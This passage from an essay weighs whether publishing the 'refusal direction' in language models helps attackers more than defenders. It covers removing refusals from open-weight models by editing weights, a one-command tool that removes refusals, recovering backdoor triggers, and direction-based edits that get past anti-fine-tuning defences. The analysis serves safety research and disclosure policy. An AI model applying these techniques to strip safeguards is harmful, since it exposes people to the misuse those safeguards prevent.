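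The reply is that publication helps attackers immediately, while defenders still have to turn the finding into a training method, pay for it and accept its side effects. ReFAT, for example, made some models refuse innocent requests more often. The developer of an open model must also finish the repair before release, but attackers can apply later discoveries to every model already released. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw before publishing it so that the company can fix it first. That would have helped little with the refusal direction, because nobody can repair copies people have already downloaded.

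Arditi and colleagues accepted that their method makes it slightly easier to jailbreak open models, but argued that it doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights, since fine-tuning could already do the same. Hufe and colleagues published their code and their repaired models along with a warning about misuse. Young released most of the edited models from his study but withheld the five versions of one Gemma model. Researchers have mostly published their work and withheld particular files.

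### Open and closed models

Attackers can use the refusal direction directly against an open model. They can't edit a closed model's weights or add a vector to its activations, so an internal finding helps them only if it leads to an input that works as an attack. Finding one was trivial with CLIP, because the neurons responded to words that anyone can write down. It is harder with a refusal direction, which doesn't correspond to any obvious wording. An attacker would have to search for text that suppresses it, most easily on an open model, and hope that the text also works on the closed one.

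Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a backdoor's trigger from its known effect. They trained steering vectors that produce the effect, then looked for similar sparse autoencoder features that might describe the trigger. This worked in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* also reports that some techniques could flag a tampered model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

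Attackers on closed models would not necessarily do worse than these defenders, who couldn't recover an input from a vector even with white-box access. A defender has to find one particular trigger, while an attacker can use any prompt that works, and there may be very many of those.

The developer of a closed model can meanwhile apply every published method to it without revealing the results. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a method that is useful for both attack and defense. The steering vectors it learns made one model stop refusing requests, and they also detected backdoors that the researcher had planted in another. Anyone can use the method for either purpose on an open model, but only the developer can use it on a closed one. The case for publishing is therefore much stronger for closed models, provided that the findings don't translate into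 words as easily as CLIP's did.

### What would have happened without the paper

Whether publishing the refusal direction did more harm than good depends on what attackers would have done without it, and many had an alternative. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of criminal uses of uncensored models, found that 42 such models appeared on Hugging Face in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. The growth began about a year before the refusal direction was public. The most downloaded of the study's 11,598 models is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model released in 2023 without refusal training. Its 20 million downloads are about 11% of the total.

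Young recounts that other researchers were extracting directions for concepts such as harmlessness, and steering refusal in Llama 2, at around the same time. If Arditi and colleagues had kept their paper private, someone else would probably have published something similar soon.

Even so, the finding probably made a difference. According to 10a Labs, removing refusals required knowing how transformers work until November 2025, when a free tool made it possible with one command. New altered models, not counting copies, averaged 89 a month in the 22 months before the tool and 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The tool accounted for 54% of new ones in early 2026. Other methods therefore still produced roughly 155 a month, more than the earlier average of 89, so the tool didn't simply replace them.

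The surge came more than a year after the paper, which suggests that convenient software did more to make the attack easier than the scientific result alone. The increase in models also didn't clearly lead to more use. New applications were already multiplying in mid-2025, before the tool existed, and 10a Labs links this to easier ways of distributing models.

The argument that fine-tuning could already remove refusals would also weaken if developers learned to prevent harmful fine-tuning, because the refusal direction would then give attackers a way around those defences. Young cites tests on Llama 3.1 8B of defences designed to prevent such fine-tuning. An attacker who tried 96 versions of the direction-based edit and kept the best one still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

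A monthly count of altered models for 2024, broken down by technique, would show whether direction-based edits replaced fine-tuned models or added to them. Estimating the harm would also require records of incidents that identify the model and the technique used to alter it. The benefit is just as hard to measure because developers rarely disclose which defences they used in training.
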